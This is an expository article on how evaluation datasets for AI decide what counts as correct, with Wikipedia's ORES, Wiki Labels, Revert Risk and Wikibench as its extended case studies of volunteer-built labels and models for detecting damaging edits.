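# Community-driven construction of AI evaluation datasets: Wikipedia and comparable projects

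## How an evaluation dataset decides what counts as correct

An evaluation dataset is a set of examples with answers attached, which developers use to test an AI system. The system answers each example, and a scoring rule, or metric, measures how closely its answers match the attached ones. Researchers call the attached answers reference labels or "ground truth", and a dataset together with its metric a benchmark. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) lists the people who use the scores: engineers looking for errors, buyers choosing between models, operators and regulators judging whether a system is fit to deploy, and researchers who want a general picture of what a model can do.

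When developers test whether an AI system can spot a toxic comment or a harmful change to an encyclopedia, the right answer depends partly on whom one asks, unlike the answers in an arithmetic test, which people rarely dispute. Developers and hired annotators usually decide the answer. In community-driven curation, members of a community choose the examples, label them and set the rules for labelling. The obvious choice is the affected community, meaning the people who use the system or whom it judges or depicts. Wikipedia's volunteers have tried this several times, for instance with the labelling system that *Wikibench* (Kuo, Kim and colleagues, 2024) describes.

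### What happens to an edit on Wikipedia

Anyone can edit most Wikipedia articles, and edits go live without review. Patrollers watch recent edits and undo, or "revert", the harmful ones. English Wikipedia received about 142,000 edits a day when *ORES* (Halfaker and Geiger, 2019) described the machine-learning service that scores edits for its volunteers. At ten edits a minute, checking every edit across all language versions would have taken 483 hours of work a day, so patrollers rely on models to pick out the edits most likely to do harm.

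The Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that owns the servers, leaves nearly all decisions about content to the volunteers. They settle disputes on each article's talk page and aim for consensus, reached more by argument than by counting votes. They also presume good faith, allowing that an editor who damaged an article may have meant to improve it.

Suppose a newcomer without an account edits the article on the small town where they live. They change the population from 8,412 to "over 9,000 now", which may well be right, and delete the footnote to the census. Forty seconds later a patroller reverts the edit with the comment "unsourced". Six decisions determine whether this edit is used to test a damage-detecting model, and which answer counts as correct: which examples to include, which concept to label, how to word its definition, who labels the examples, how the labellers settle disagreements,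 and who may use the resulting dataset.

### The example, the concept and the definition

A random sample of Wikipedia edits will contain few harmful ones. In one English Wikipedia test set that Halfaker and Geiger report, 743 of 19,445 edits were damaging, under 4 percent. A builder who wants more might search for profanity instead, but that would leave out harmful edits that contain none. A model could then misjudge every edit of that kind without lowering its score. Builders often choose items because they are convenient. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that 12.3 percent took all their items from conveniently available data and another 27.0 percent took some of them from such data.

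What counts as correct also depends on the concept a label is meant to capture. The town edit did some damage by removing a source, but the newcomer who made it meant well. A dataset that labels only damage puts the newcomer in the same class as someone who fills the page with insults, although patrollers want to respond to the two very differently.

The word "damaging" still needs a definition. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, borrow a distinction from the social sciences between a background concept, the loose set of meanings people attach to a word, and a systematized concept, an explicit definition tied to things an observer can check. The town edit might not count as damaging if the word means "makes the article less accurate", because the new figure could be true, but it does count if the word means "removes a reliable source without replacing it". Wallach and colleagues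 want the definition written down before anyone builds the tools that apply it, so that people who do not build models can argue about it. Otherwise the choice is recorded only in annotator instructions and scoring code, where few outsiders will find it. People are likely to disagree about such definitions. Bean and colleagues found that 78.2 percent of the benchmark papers defined what they measured, and they judged 47.8 percent of those definitions to be contested.

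### Who labels, and what a revert records

A crowdworker who does not know Wikipedia's sourcing rules might approve an edit to a town's article because the number in it looks plausible. A patroller would notice the missing footnote, and a resident of the town might know that the census is out of date.

The builder can also do without labellers. The town edit has already been reverted, and a script can mark every reverted edit as damaging. Such trace data, or records of past behaviour, is easy to collect in huge quantities. But as Kuo and colleagues point out, editors revert for reasons other than damage, much as Reddit users downvote posts that break no rule. Perhaps our patroller was in a hurry, or habitually distrusted editors without accounts. Given more time, the same patroller might say that someone should have restored the footnote and thanked the newcomer. A model that copied the patroller's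 habit would score well if the labels came from reverts, but badly if they came from the patroller's considered judgment.

A deliberate label is a judgement someone makes to state the right answer. The line between deliberate labels and traces is not perfectly sharp, because many Wikipedias have a formal process for grading articles, and reviewers' grades are traces of careful judgement.

### African American English and toxicity labels

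The best-known evidence that deliberate labels can also go wrong is *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019), which examined two collections of tweets that crowdworkers had labelled for toxic language. It used each tweet's vocabulary to estimate how likely the tweet was to be in African American English, a dialect common among Black Americans. That estimate correlated at 0.42 with the label "offensive" in a collection of about 25,000 tweets, and at 0.35 with the label "abusive" in one of about 100,000.

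They then trained a classifier on each collection. The one trained on the smaller set flagged 46.3 percent of the inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0 percent of those in white-aligned English. Its overall accuracy was higher on the African American English tweets, 94.3 percent compared with 87.5, so anyone who read only the accuracy figures would have concluded that it worked better for speakers of African American English.

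A correlation could mean that the tweets really differed in content, and Sap and colleagues say they assume the average tweet is no more toxic in one dialect than another. Their labelling experiment gives stronger evidence. New crowdworkers rated 1,351 tweets on a scale from 0 to 1. The average rating of African American English tweets as offensive to anyone was 0.55, compared with 0.44 among workers who had been told the likely dialect or asked to consider the author's likely race. The tweets were the same, so the difference came from what the labellers knew. But three quarters of the workers were white, and the experiment did not measure how speakers of the dialect would have rated the tweets.

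Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, found the same pattern in classifiers trained on five Twitter datasets. Recruiting annotators by demographic category, the obvious remedy, may change less than hoped. In the experiments of *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), annotators' race made no difference to how they rated African American English posts, but their scores on a scale of racist beliefs did.

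### Three ways to treat disagreement

Say five editors label the town edit, and three call it damaging.

Under majority vote, the dataset records "damaging" and drops the two dissenting labels. A more refined version weights labellers by reliability. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) traces it to a 1979 method by Dawid and Skene, which assumes that each item *i* has one hidden true label *z*ᵢ. The probability that labeller *j* gives a particular answer, written *p*(*y*ᵢⱼ | *z*ᵢ, *a*ⱼ), depends on that true label and on the labeller's error pattern *a*ⱼ. The method estimates both the true labels and the error patterns from the data. It will rate an editor who consistently takes the newcomer's side as unreliable.

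That can do harm because disagreement isn't mostly carelessness. The literature review in *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) cites work by Pavlick and Kwiatkowski in which disagreement over the meaning of sentences persisted no matter how many ratings they collected. Disagreement sometimes follows social lines. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) gives the example of men rating the same chatbot responses as less toxic than women did.

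Another option is to keep all the labels. The town edit is then recorded as 60 percent damaging and 40 percent not, and the metric compares the model's distribution with the editors'. If a model puts 90 percent on "damaging", its Manhattan distance from the editors is |0.9 − 0.6| + |0.1 − 0.4| = 0.6; a model that put 60 percent there would score 0, an exact match. This method preserves minority labels, but also mistakes. Xu and Jurgens cite a study in which annotators contradicted themselves about a quarter of the time. A patroller also still has to choose between reverting the edit and leaving it.

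Labellers can discuss a disagreement to find out what kind it is. In *Judgment Sieve* (2023), crowdworkers who had disagreed met online in groups of two or three and could not leave until someone had proposed a guideline for later labellers. Our two dissenters may have missed the deleted footnote, in which case they will agree after a minute's discussion. Or they may believe that editors should ask newcomers for a source before reverting them, in which case discussion will only make that view clearer.

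Groups also put pressure on annotators. When annotators in *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (2025) worked alone, half of them marked certain sentences as "ableist but not anti-autistic". Working together, they applied only "explicitly anti-autistic" to those sentences and felt less confident about calling any sentence not ableist. The group lost a distinction that individuals had drawn, which is a good reason to record individual labels before discussion. Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) reviewed 346 papers on data labelling in *The Consensus Trap* and favour both discussion and methods that keep dissent visible.

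### Who may use the result

A volunteer might use the finished label on the town edit to tune a patrol tool, or a company might use it to train a model, with quite different consequences for the next newcomer. Labels also have effects beyond the uses anyone planned. Sap and colleagues showed that Perspective, a toxicity detector trained on crowdworkers' labels, rated "I saw his ass yesterday" 95 percent toxic and "I saw him yesterday" 6 percent. Perspective later supplied the automatic scores for RealToxicityPrompts, a benchmark that Branford and Kraft describe as an accepted standard for toxicity.

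Jo and Gebru (2019), in *Lessons from Archives*, argue that people who build datasets should learn from archivists, who have faced these questions for much longer. Machine-learning researchers tend to collect whatever is available on the web, an approach Jo and Gebru call laissez-faire. Archivists intervene by writing a mission statement about what the collection is for, turning it into a collecting policy, appraising material against that policy, and recording their decisions. Community archives go further, because the group that the collection represents also owns it. Jo and Gebru's main example is Mukurtu, a platform on which Indigenous communities describe their own materials in their own vocabulary, flag what is sensitive, and set who may see and circulate it. Of the six decisions, those communities control the examples, the definitions and the use.

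Jo and Gebru argue by analogy; they built no dataset and ran no comparison. They concede that archival methods are expensive at machine-learning scale, that commercial developers have different motives from archivists, and that careful selection concentrates power in the people who do the selecting. Some critics of community archives also complain that quality falls as the number of contributors grows. The analogy is also limited because an archive can keep two conflicting accounts, while most scoring rules require one answer.

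### Precision, recall and AUC

With the labels fixed, scoring is arithmetic. Here are six invented edits, with a model's estimate of how likely each is to be damaging.

| Edit | Reference label | Model's score |
|---|---|---|
| Insult pasted into an article | damaging | 0.9 |
| Repetitive paragraph cut | harmless | 0.7 |
| Town population changed | damaging | 0.6 |
| Spelling corrected | harmless | 0.3 |
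| Sourced date added | harmless | 0.2 |
| Broken link repaired | harmless | 0.1 |

If a tool flags every edit scored above 0.5, it flags three edits, two of which are damaging. Precision, the share of flagged edits that are damaging, is 2/3. Recall, the share of damaging edits that the tool flags, is 2/2. Raising the threshold to 0.8 increases precision to 1 but lowers recall to 1/2.

AUC (area under the curve) needs no threshold. It is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen damaging edit above a randomly chosen harmless one. Two damaging and four harmless edits make eight pairs, and the model orders all of them correctly except the town edit and the cut paragraph. The AUC is therefore 7/8, or 0.875, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

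Changing the disputed label on the town edit to "harmless" makes the same model score better on one measure and worse on another. AUC rises to a perfect 1, because the insult outranks all five harmless edits, but precision at the 0.5 threshold falls from 2/3 to 1/3.

A model can score well on one measure and much worse on another at full scale as well. The English Wikipedia model that Halfaker and Geiger tested on 19,445 edits had an AUC of 0.923, but it caught only 412 of the 743 damaging edits and wrongly flagged 713 others, so little more than a third of its flags were correct.

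### Coverage, and three claims about participation

Coverage is the share of the concepts that matter to a community that a dataset tests, and none of these numbers measures it. Bean and colleagues use the related term content validity for whether a test represents all the important aspects of what it is meant to measure. If patrollers care about vandalism, missing sources, advertising, copied text and the treatment of newcomers, a dataset that tests only for vandalism covers one of those five concepts, and adding a million more labelled examples of vandalism would not increase its coverage.

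The gaps found in a benchmark depend on who writes the list of concepts it is checked against. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (2025) took its list from the internal workings of a language model, Llama 3.1 8B, and found that 314 concepts, about 1 percent, were entirely missing from a set of ten benchmarks. Discussions of English Premier League football were among the best covered. A list based on a community's concerns could look very different.

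Advocates of participation often run together three claims that need separate evidence.

Showing that participation makes labels more accurate would require members and outsiders to label the same examples under the same definition, and someone to check both sets against a standard that neither group produced. A new census could provide that standard for the town's population. No such standard exists for toxicity, but a reasonable substitute is to test which labels better predict the judgements of a new sample of members. Using the participating members' own labels as the standard would guarantee that those labels scored as more accurate. Munir and colleagues give some support to the claim that participation improves accuracy, citing work in which people with direct experience of a subject labelled it more accurately than paid crowdworkers.

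Legitimacy depends on whether the affected people had a real chance to take part, can contest the result, and accept it even when they lost the argument. Interviews and continued use provide evidence of this, but agreement statistics do not. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023) separates instrumental reasons for participation (it yields better outcomes) from normative ones (including affected people is right in itself). On the normative view, participation can be worthwhile even if it doesn't change any labels.

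The claim that participation brings in missing concepts should be tested with a before-and-after comparison. Outsiders list what they would test before hearing from the community. They then get the same time and money as the community to improve their list, since anyone who takes a second look will find something to add. The new concepts should also change the results when systems are tested. For the town edit, a newcomer might propose the label "likely to drive away a new contributor". Even if editors relabeled the whole dataset for damage, with perfect accuracy and everyone's consent, the dataset would still not test for this.

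## Wiki Labels and ORES: volunteers label edits for Wikipedia's own models

For most of Wikipedia's history, whoever could write a damage detector decided what it looked for. In the fifteen years before ORES, Halfaker and Geiger count only three machine-learning projects that scored edits live for a whole language version. All three began on English Wikipedia, and their builders designed each model for one tool. Nearly all the early patrol tools were built by or for "vandal fighters" who wanted to remove bad edits quickly. The tools did that well, but newcomers began to get templated warnings instead of personal messages. Halfaker and Geiger link this change to a steady decline in the number of editors.

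ORES (Objective Revision Evaluation Service) went online in July 2015. Halfaker, who led its development at the Wikimedia Foundation, wanted a much wider range of editors to help decide what the models should detect. A companion tool, Wiki Labels, collected volunteers' judgements of edits and articles. Those judgements served as training data for many of the models and as the reference labels for testing them.

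### What ORES served, and how a community asked for a model

A program would send ORES the number of an edit and the name of a model, such as the one that predicted whether an edit to English Wikipedia was damaging. About a second later, ORES would return a prediction (for example, "false") and a probability (0.90). Other models graded whole articles or guessed their topic. ORES made no changes to Wikipedia itself. Volunteers decided whether to show the scores in a patrol tool, feed them to a bot or ignore them. By 2020, ORES offered 110 models covering 44 languages.

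Halfaker and Geiger estimate that a reasonably good model cuts the number of edits patrollers must check by 90 percent. In their example, 24 volunteers working two hours a day could then do the work of 240. On a small wiki, one or two people could keep up with vandalism part-time.

An editor who wanted a model sent the ORES team a request. For article quality, the request form included questions about how editors on that wiki graded articles and which levels they used. The team judged whether the model was feasible and worked out with the requester what it should predict. If the wiki already had usable records of editors' decisions, the team extracted labels from them. Otherwise, it asked the community to label examples by hand. The team then built a first version, which editors tried out and criticised.

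### A labelling campaign, step by step

The Wiki Labels interface called each such effort a "campaign". Volunteers worked through it in "worksets", small batches of unfinished tasks, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *[Discuss] Terms used in the Wiki labels interface*. Phabricator is the public site where Wikimedia's developers track their work. The same discussion includes a concern that "campaign" would make newcomers think of politics or advertising.

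A Wikimedia Phabricator checklist for setting up the Indonesian Wikipedia campaign includes translating the form and the interface, listing the wiki's trusted user groups, running a "prelabel" script and loading the edits. The list of trusted groups suggests that the script set aside edits by established accounts, so that volunteers could focus on the doubtful ones. If so, an editor's standing affected the dataset before any volunteer looked at it.

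The team and the requester also agreed on a sample of edits. The 2015 English campaign covered about 20,000 edits, and some models needed tens of thousands of examples. Each volunteer then requested a batch of edits, called a workset, and saw them one at a time beside a short form with questions such as "Is this edit damaging?" Usually only one volunteer judged each edit.

Wiki Labels hid the name of the person who had made the edit, which most of Wikipedia's review tools display. A labeller looking at the town edit from the previous section would see the new population figure and the missing footnote, but would not know that the newcomer had no account. Halfaker and Geiger hoped that hiding the name would reduce bias against certain kinds of editors, but they acknowledge that it does nothing about bias against certain kinds of content. It also prevented labellers from checking the person's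 other edits, as patrollers can when they wonder whether someone means well.

Some labelling campaigns went quickly, while others made very slow progress. According to Wikimedia Phabricator, Estonian volunteers completed theirs, and the team trained and deployed models from the labels. Halfak (2016) opened the corresponding task for Vietnamese Wikipedia, *Complete viwiki edit quality campaign*. Volunteers there finished labelling six years after the launch, and Wikipedia had changed considerably since the oldest judgements were made.

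### How "damaging" became two questions

The ORES team learned from talking to patrollers that "damaging" was too broad a label for patrolling work. Patrollers called an edit vandalism if its author seemed interested only in causing harm. If the damage looked like a good-faith mistake, they believed it called for a careful, constructive reply.

The team therefore put two questions on the form, one about harm to the article and one about the editor's intent. The answers can combine in four ways.

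| | Good faith | Bad faith |
|---|---|---|
| **Damaging** | Town population changed, source deleted | Insult pasted into an article |
| **Not damaging** | Spelling corrected | Supposedly impossible |

Each question got its own model. Patrollers could now look only for probable vandalism, while editors who wanted to help newcomers could look for edits that were probably damaging but well meant. Wikipedia's Recent Changes page, which lists edits as they arrive, later offered both models as filters that editors could combine. RTInsights' *Wikipedia AI Software Looks to Banish Trolls* lists a third edit model that ORES had launched with, which predicted whether someone would revert an edit. Revert predictions do not separate vandalism from well-meant damage, since patrollers revert both.

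The form's yes/no buttons caused trouble because "yes" was the bad answer when the form asked whether an edit was damaging, but the good answer when it asked whether the edit was made in good faith. A developer searching the English labels found 203 edits marked both "not damaging" and "bad faith", a combination the developer thought "should be impossible", according to Wikimedia Phabricator. The team replaced "yes" and "no" with descriptive words.

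The 203 contradictions amount to about 1 percent of the English sample, but the real number of slips was probably higher. A volunteer who approved of an edit should have clicked "no" and then "yes". Clicking "no" twice produced a contradiction that a search could find, but clicking "yes" twice recorded the edit as a well-meant mistake, which looks valid. Each edit had only one labeller, so there was no second label to expose the error. It is also debatable whether answering "no" twice is always a contradiction, since a person can add a true and well-sourced fact out of spite.

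The good-faith label is the best example from ORES of participation adding a concept that outsiders might have missed. It came from conversations with patrollers before anyone had labelled an edit. But Halfaker and Geiger had already published research on how patrolling drove newcomers away, and had built a tool for mentoring them, so they might well have thought of the distinction themselves. Nobody recorded what the engineers would have asked without the patrollers' advice. Newcomers had no part in creating the label, which records an experienced editor's guess about what somebody else intended.

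### Portuguese and Basque: two ways to label article quality

Many requests were for models that grade articles. Most language versions have a process for assessing them, often one that began as a way to choose the front page's daily featured article. English Wikipedia uses seven grades, Italian five and Tamil three. Even wikis with the same scale may apply it differently, and standards change over time. English labels therefore can't simply serve as the correct answers for other wikis, as Dutch editors also pointed out when they discussed a model of their own.

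Portuguese Wikipedia already had grades to reuse. A volunteer called GoEThe heard about ORES at a conference and filed a request. The engineers asked how Portuguese editors, bots and templates had assigned grades over the years, and concluded that editors had applied a well-defined scale consistently through one common template. A second volunteer, who did not edit Portuguese Wikipedia, helped write scripts to extract the grades. A third, He7d3r, contributed a list of imprecise or exaggerated Portuguese words, such as *visionário* and *brilhante*, for the model to take into account.

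Even grades that reviewers had given deliberately needed interpretation. On several wikis, the team misunderstood what a template had once meant, and editors who knew the history had to correct the team.

Basque Wikipedia, a much smaller project, had never graded its articles, but it had a draft quality scale and a volunteer who wanted a model. The team and the volunteer used rough signs of quality, such as article length, to pick a sample spread across the expected levels. They loaded it into Wiki Labels with a form that matched the draft scale. Because the Basque editors supplied both the definition of quality and the labels, they had more influence over what counted as correct than their Portuguese colleagues, who worked with past grades.

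After the model had been in use for a year, the Basque volunteer noticed that it gave too much weight to category links, which file an article under a subject. At the volunteer's request, the team removed these links from the model's inputs and retrained it. Its test scores fell slightly, but editors reported that its grades matched their own idea of quality better.

One explanation is that well-categorised articles in the labelled sample also tended to be good, so counting links helped the model on the test but irritated editors in practice. Another is that editors had asked for the change and were inclined to like the result. Halfaker and Geiger give no figures for the scores or for the editors' opinions. Having editors grade new articles before seeing either model's answer could have settled the question.

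### What the lists of mistakes changed

Editors also tested the models in a way the ORES team had not planned. After the team deployed a damage model on Italian Wikipedia, it asked Rotpunkt, the volunteer who had requested the model, to gather feedback. Rotpunkt set up a wiki page where patrollers could report false positives (good edits that the model had flagged). Within hours they were sorting the reports under headings.

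One heading was "correzioni verbo avere", corrections to the verb "to have". The Italian word *ha* means "has", but ORES treated it as laughter, because English-speaking vandals write "ha" on wikis in many languages. The engineers removed "ha" from the Italian list of informal words and kept "hahaha". Halfaker and Geiger report a clear improvement, again without numbers. They think they might never have found the bug on their own.

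On Spanish Wikipedia, a volunteer wrote a bot called PatruBOT to revert any edit that ORES scored above a threshold, but set the threshold far too low. Confused editors asked the ORES team why their edits had scored badly. Spanish Wikipedians collected examples of the bot's behaviour on wiki pages, agreed that it made too many mistakes, and had an administrator block it. They could do this without the ORES team's permission or any knowledge of precision and recall. In 2018 another bot, SeroBOT, took over with a stricter threshold.

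Other complaints concerned editors without accounts. In response, the team rescored its test edits as if anonymous or newly registered editors had made all of them. Its existing type of model flagged nearly all of the edits as damaging. A newer type still distinguished good edits from bad, so the team adopted it. Wiki Labels had hidden the author from the labellers, but the model used information about the author as an input, so it could still penalise newcomers.

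Editors chose the examples in these lists, which they could not do in a Wiki Labels campaign. But a list of reported mistakes doesn't include the total number of edits the model scored, so fifty wrongly flagged corrections of *ha* reveal a bug but not how often the model errs. A page of false positives also leaves out the vandalism that the model missed. Halfaker and Geiger proposed a searchable database of reported mistakes as future work. Levonian, Hagen and colleagues (2024) later built *ORES-Inspect*, a web tool that editors could use to audit the edit-quality model.

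### The English damage model's test results

A confusion matrix, which sets the labels against the model's predictions, gives the full results of the English damage model's test on 19,445 edits.

| | Model predicts damaging | Model predicts harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Labelled damaging** | 412 | 331 | 743 |
| **Labelled harmless** | 713 | 17,989 | 18,702 |

The model's predictions matched the labels on 18,401 edits, or 94.6 percent. A model that never flagged anything would have matched on 96.2 percent while catching no damage, so accuracy is a poor measure when damage is rare.

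The counts give a precision of 412/1,125, or 0.37, while ORES published 0.34. The difference comes from an adjustment for how common damage is. Damaging edits made up 3.8 percent of the test set, but the ORES code assumes a rate of 3.4 percent on Wikipedia as a whole. If *r* is recall, *f* the share of harmless edits that the model flags, and *p* the rate of damage, then

precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

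With *r* = 0.555, *f* = 0.038 and *p* = 0.034, precision is 0.34. The same model would have lower precision on a wiki with less vandalism.

Patrollers could also lower the threshold to about 0.3. This raised recall to 75 percent and still let them skip 88 percent of edits, but only about one flag in five was correct. That is tolerable when a person checks each flag. For a bot that reverts edits automatically, Halfaker and Geiger suggest a precision of at least 0.9.

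All these figures depend on the volunteers' labels being correct. ORES used cross-validation, in which developers train a model on part of the labelled data, test it on the rest, and rotate the parts. The model was therefore never tested on an edit it had trained on, but the training and test labels came from the same pool of volunteers using the same form. Some of the 713 apparent false alarms may have been damaging edits that a volunteer mistakenly labelled as not damaging.

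### Labelling alone, on another site, with staff approval

Wikipedians normally settle disagreements by talking, but Wiki Labels gave them no way to discuss an edit. Suppose three in five editors would call the town edit damaging. If one randomly chosen editor labels it, there is a 60% chance that the dataset records "damaging" and a 40% chance that it records "harmless", and neither label shows that editors disagree. Without second labels, nobody could measure how common such edits were.

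The labelling also moved away from Wikipedia. Volunteers at first labelled edits through a gadget that they installed on the wiki. Sarabadani (2017), in *new version of wiki labels january 8th 2017*, announced that they could now go directly to a separate website, without installing anything. Editors browsing Wikipedia would not come across the labelling there by chance, because it was separate from the talk pages and edit histories where they check each other's work.

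The ORES team had to approve every model and could change or remove it later, so editors could not upload a dataset and publish a model on their own. Halfaker and Geiger describe this as "a somewhat stronger gatekeeping role than we initially envisioned". The team turned down several requests for a plagiarism detector, mainly because it had neither a database of copyrighted text nor enough computing power. It had no written policy on which models to refuse for ethical reasons, though Halfaker and Geiger give the example of a model that guesses an anonymous editor's demographic profile.

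The ORES team describes itself as a steward acting on behalf of the wikis, and argues that control was looser once a model existed, because anyone could use its scores without asking. The PatruBOT case supports this. The team never had more than three paid staff and three volunteers, and it usually handled no more than two requests at once. So a community's chance of getting a model depended partly on the team's time and partly on having someone like GoEThe or Rotpunkt to push for it.

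Most of this evidence comes from the people who built ORES. The volunteers named in the Portuguese and Basque cases checked the accounts of those cases, which makes the details more trustworthy, but the process had worked for them. Halfaker and Geiger did not survey editors who ignored the campaigns or whose requests failed.

### What has replaced ORES and Wiki Labels

The Wikimedia Foundation has retired ORES as a service. In 2023 it moved the models to Lift Wing, a newer hosting system, and kept old tools running through a substitute called ores-legacy. Under a plan on Wikimedia Phabricator, staff could begin dismantling the original servers once ores-legacy handled all the traffic. A later complaint on Phabricator cites an official documentation page that still described ORES as hosting about 110 models.

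The Foundation kept the damaging and good-faith models after the move but stopped developing them. It now favours the Revert Risk models, which estimate how likely editors are to revert an edit. In Wikimedia Phabricator's *Help migrate WikiLoop*, staff offer these to a tool's developers as a more precise replacement for the older pair. The Wikibench field study later used editors' own labels to compare the old and new models.

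The main attraction of Revert Risk is that one version works in any language, so a wiki can use it without running a labelling campaign. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Add revertrisk-language-agnostic to RecentChanges filters* presents it as a supplement on wikis that have the older models and as a first filter on those that don't. Staff plan to bring it to more than 150 further Wikipedias, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *WE 1.3.4 Roll out Revert Risk Filters to Wikis that don't have*. ORES, by comparison, had reached 44 languages after five years.

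Responsibility for initiating a model's deployment has also shifted from editors to staff. Under ORES, someone on the wiki asked for a model, but for Revert Risk, staff set out to identify suitable wikis by criteria such as traffic and the number of active administrators, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Identify highest impact wikis to deploy recent changes revert risk language agnostic*.

Wiki Labels was already little used by then. In 2022, staff considered dropping its databases but decided against it. One of them estimates in Wikimedia Phabricator's *Upgrade wikilabels databases to buster/bullseye* that people used the tool perhaps once or twice a year, but notes that new and updated ORES models depended on it. The team restored the site "at least for the moment", according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Move Wikilabels Postgres Instances to VMs*, and moved the data to a new server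 that November. Revert Risk needs no labeling campaigns, so the tool has lost most of its purpose.

Patrollers on the newly added wikis have a filter that earlier volunteers there did not. It does not account for an editor's intent, though, and may well list a newcomer's good-faith change to a population figure alongside a pasted insult.

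## Wikibench: how editors select, label and discuss edits

Wikibench lets editors choose edits to label, see one another's labels and discuss them, all on Wikipedia. With the earlier Wiki Labels, volunteers worked outside Wikipedia, each judging alone a batch of edits that someone else had chosen. Halfaker, who had led ORES and by then worked at Microsoft, built Wikibench with Kuo and colleagues.

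Others around Wikipedia had wanted something similar. One person complained in a Wikimedia Phabricator task that many of the volunteers' labels were mistakes, and wanted editors to be able to add further labels, discuss which was right and mark it as "primary". Editors could already do this with competing statements on Wikidata, Wikipedia's sister database of facts.

### What eight Wikipedians asked for

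Before designing Wikibench, Kuo and colleagues interviewed seven Wikipedians and exchanged emails with an eighth. They started with an editor heavily involved in AI on the site, who then alerted others. Each of the eight used AI patrol tools, built them, labelled data for them, reported their errors or organised other people's efforts, and one did all five. Two of the researchers grouped the answers into four requirements.

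Editors wanted their community to control the whole process, including its rules, and wanted a system that adapts to each wiki's habits. One editor said that English Wikipedia is full of categories, while on Dutch Wikipedia having more than ten is "almost a crime".

Labelling involves judgement, so editors wanted to talk through disagreements as they do when writing articles. They expected this to reveal hidden disagreements.

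The interviewees blamed the low use of Wiki Labels largely on its separate website. Patrollers were already judging edits all day and had to do it again on the site. One interviewee compared capturing those judgements during patrol to "sticking a waterwheel in a river". This approach would also supply recent edits instead of old ones that engineers had selected.

Wiki Labels volunteers saw only their own labels. The interviewees wanted the entire dataset to be public, so that editors could find out whether others had the same trouble with a model and decide together whether to keep the model.

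How Kuo and colleagues recruited participants probably affected this list. Referrals that start with an AI insider tend to reach people who already care about the tools, and the five roles did not include an editor whose good edit had been flagged by a model. Such an editor might have asked for a chance to explain the edit before anyone labelled it.

### One edit, three pages

A patroller sees the town edit from earlier, with its new population figure and missing footnote, on the Recent Changes page. As patrollers normally do, they open its "diff" page, which shows the article before and after the edit. If they have installed Wikibench, the page also shows a small form with the two questions from Wiki Labels, about damage and good faith. The patroller can mark an answer as low-confidence and add a note, such as "removed the source".

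Submitting the form adds the edit to the dataset. Nobody draws a sample beforehand, so the dataset over-represents edits that patrollers tend to notice. Kuo and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that a later version could occasionally show patrollers edits they would not otherwise see.

When a second patroller labels the same edit, the plug-in compares their label with the primary label, which is meant to express consensus. If the two match, the plug-in shows a green message and the patroller carries on. If they differ, it shows a yellow message with an invitation to discuss the edit.

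Editors discuss each edit on its entity page. The top half shows the edit, its primary label and the reader's own label. The bottom half lists everyone's individual labels, with usernames and notes. Editors can also add or change their labels here, and the page has its own talk page, as an article does.

The campaign page shows the whole dataset as a table with one row per edit. Above the table, the "provide more labels" button moves edits that few people have judged to the top, and the "build consensus" button moves up those with the most disagreement. Editors can also look for edits whose primary label differs from their own. One participant in the trial wanted a column showing which edits already had a discussion, because disagreement among the labels didn't reliably show this.

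The campaign page also contains the label definitions and a description of the dataset. Any editor can rewrite them and raise general questions on the campaign's talk page. In Wiki Labels, by contrast, the ORES team and the person who requested the model settled such matters before the volunteers started labeling.

The entity and campaign pages are ordinary wiki pages that a script displays in a friendlier form. Kuo and colleagues kept them in one author's "sandbox", an area for experiments, to avoid disturbing the rest of the site. Meeting the third requirement seems to have helped. One participant said it was "almost like it was built-in", and another complained about the time they had spent just logging in to the old site.

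### Why the first label becomes the primary one

If the first patroller marks the town edit "damaging" and "good faith", those answers become both that patroller's individual label, which nobody else can change, and the edit's primary label, which anyone can change. Wikipedia articles also begin as one person's text, which stands until somebody rewrites it. When an editor changes a primary label, Wikibench notifies the people who labelled the edit earlier so that they can object.

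Wikibench does not count votes, in keeping with Wikipedia's principle that "polling is not a substitute for discussion". Kuo and colleagues also followed Wikipedia's custom of "bold, revert, discuss", in which editors make the change they think is right and discuss it if somebody undoes it. A message reminds anyone changing a primary label to be bold but to respect other people's views. One participant called it "smart" that the majority does not automatically win.

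Suppose an edit to a town's article changes a figure and removes its footnote, and three of five editors label the edit damaging. Under a majority vote, the final label would be "damaging." In Wikibench, the other two editors can argue that the new figure is probably right and that anyone could quickly restore the footnote. If they persuade the rest, someone changes the primary label. If they still disagree, the primary label stays as the last person to edit it left it, which could be the minority's answer.

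The rule favours whoever labels first, because an editor who disagrees with the primary label has to change it and perhaps defend the change, while one who agrees has nothing more to do. If only one person labels an edit, its "consensus" is that person's opinion, as it was in Wiki Labels.

Participants also used the primary label in different ways. One changed it before starting a discussion, "just mostly so I can actually get the person's attention". Another corrected obvious mistakes but waited for consensus when there was a real disagreement. A primary label can therefore be the result of a long discussion or an attempt to start one, and someone using the dataset would have to read the talk page to find out which.

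Anyone who can change a label can also vandalise it, so Kuo and colleagues suggest admitting only registered users on Wikipedia. If Reddit communities adopted a similar system for labelling posts, they might need to consider a user's "karma", the points a user earns from other users' approval.

### How Wikibench scores disagreement

To sort edits for the "build consensus" button, Wikibench turns each label into a number. A confident "damaging" counts as +1 and a confident "not damaging" as −1. At low confidence they count as +0.5 and −0.5. Answers about good faith get the same treatment, separately. The disagreement score is the standard deviation of these numbers, which measures how far they typically lie from their average. For *n* labels *x*₁ to *x*ₙ with average *m*,

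score = √[((*x*₁ − *m*)² + … + (*x*ₙ − *m*)²) / *n*].

If two editors confidently call the town edit damaging and a third confidently disagrees, the numbers are 1, 1 and −1, and their average is 1/3. The squared distances from that average are 4/9, 4/9 and 16/9. Their mean is 8/9, and its square root is about 0.94.

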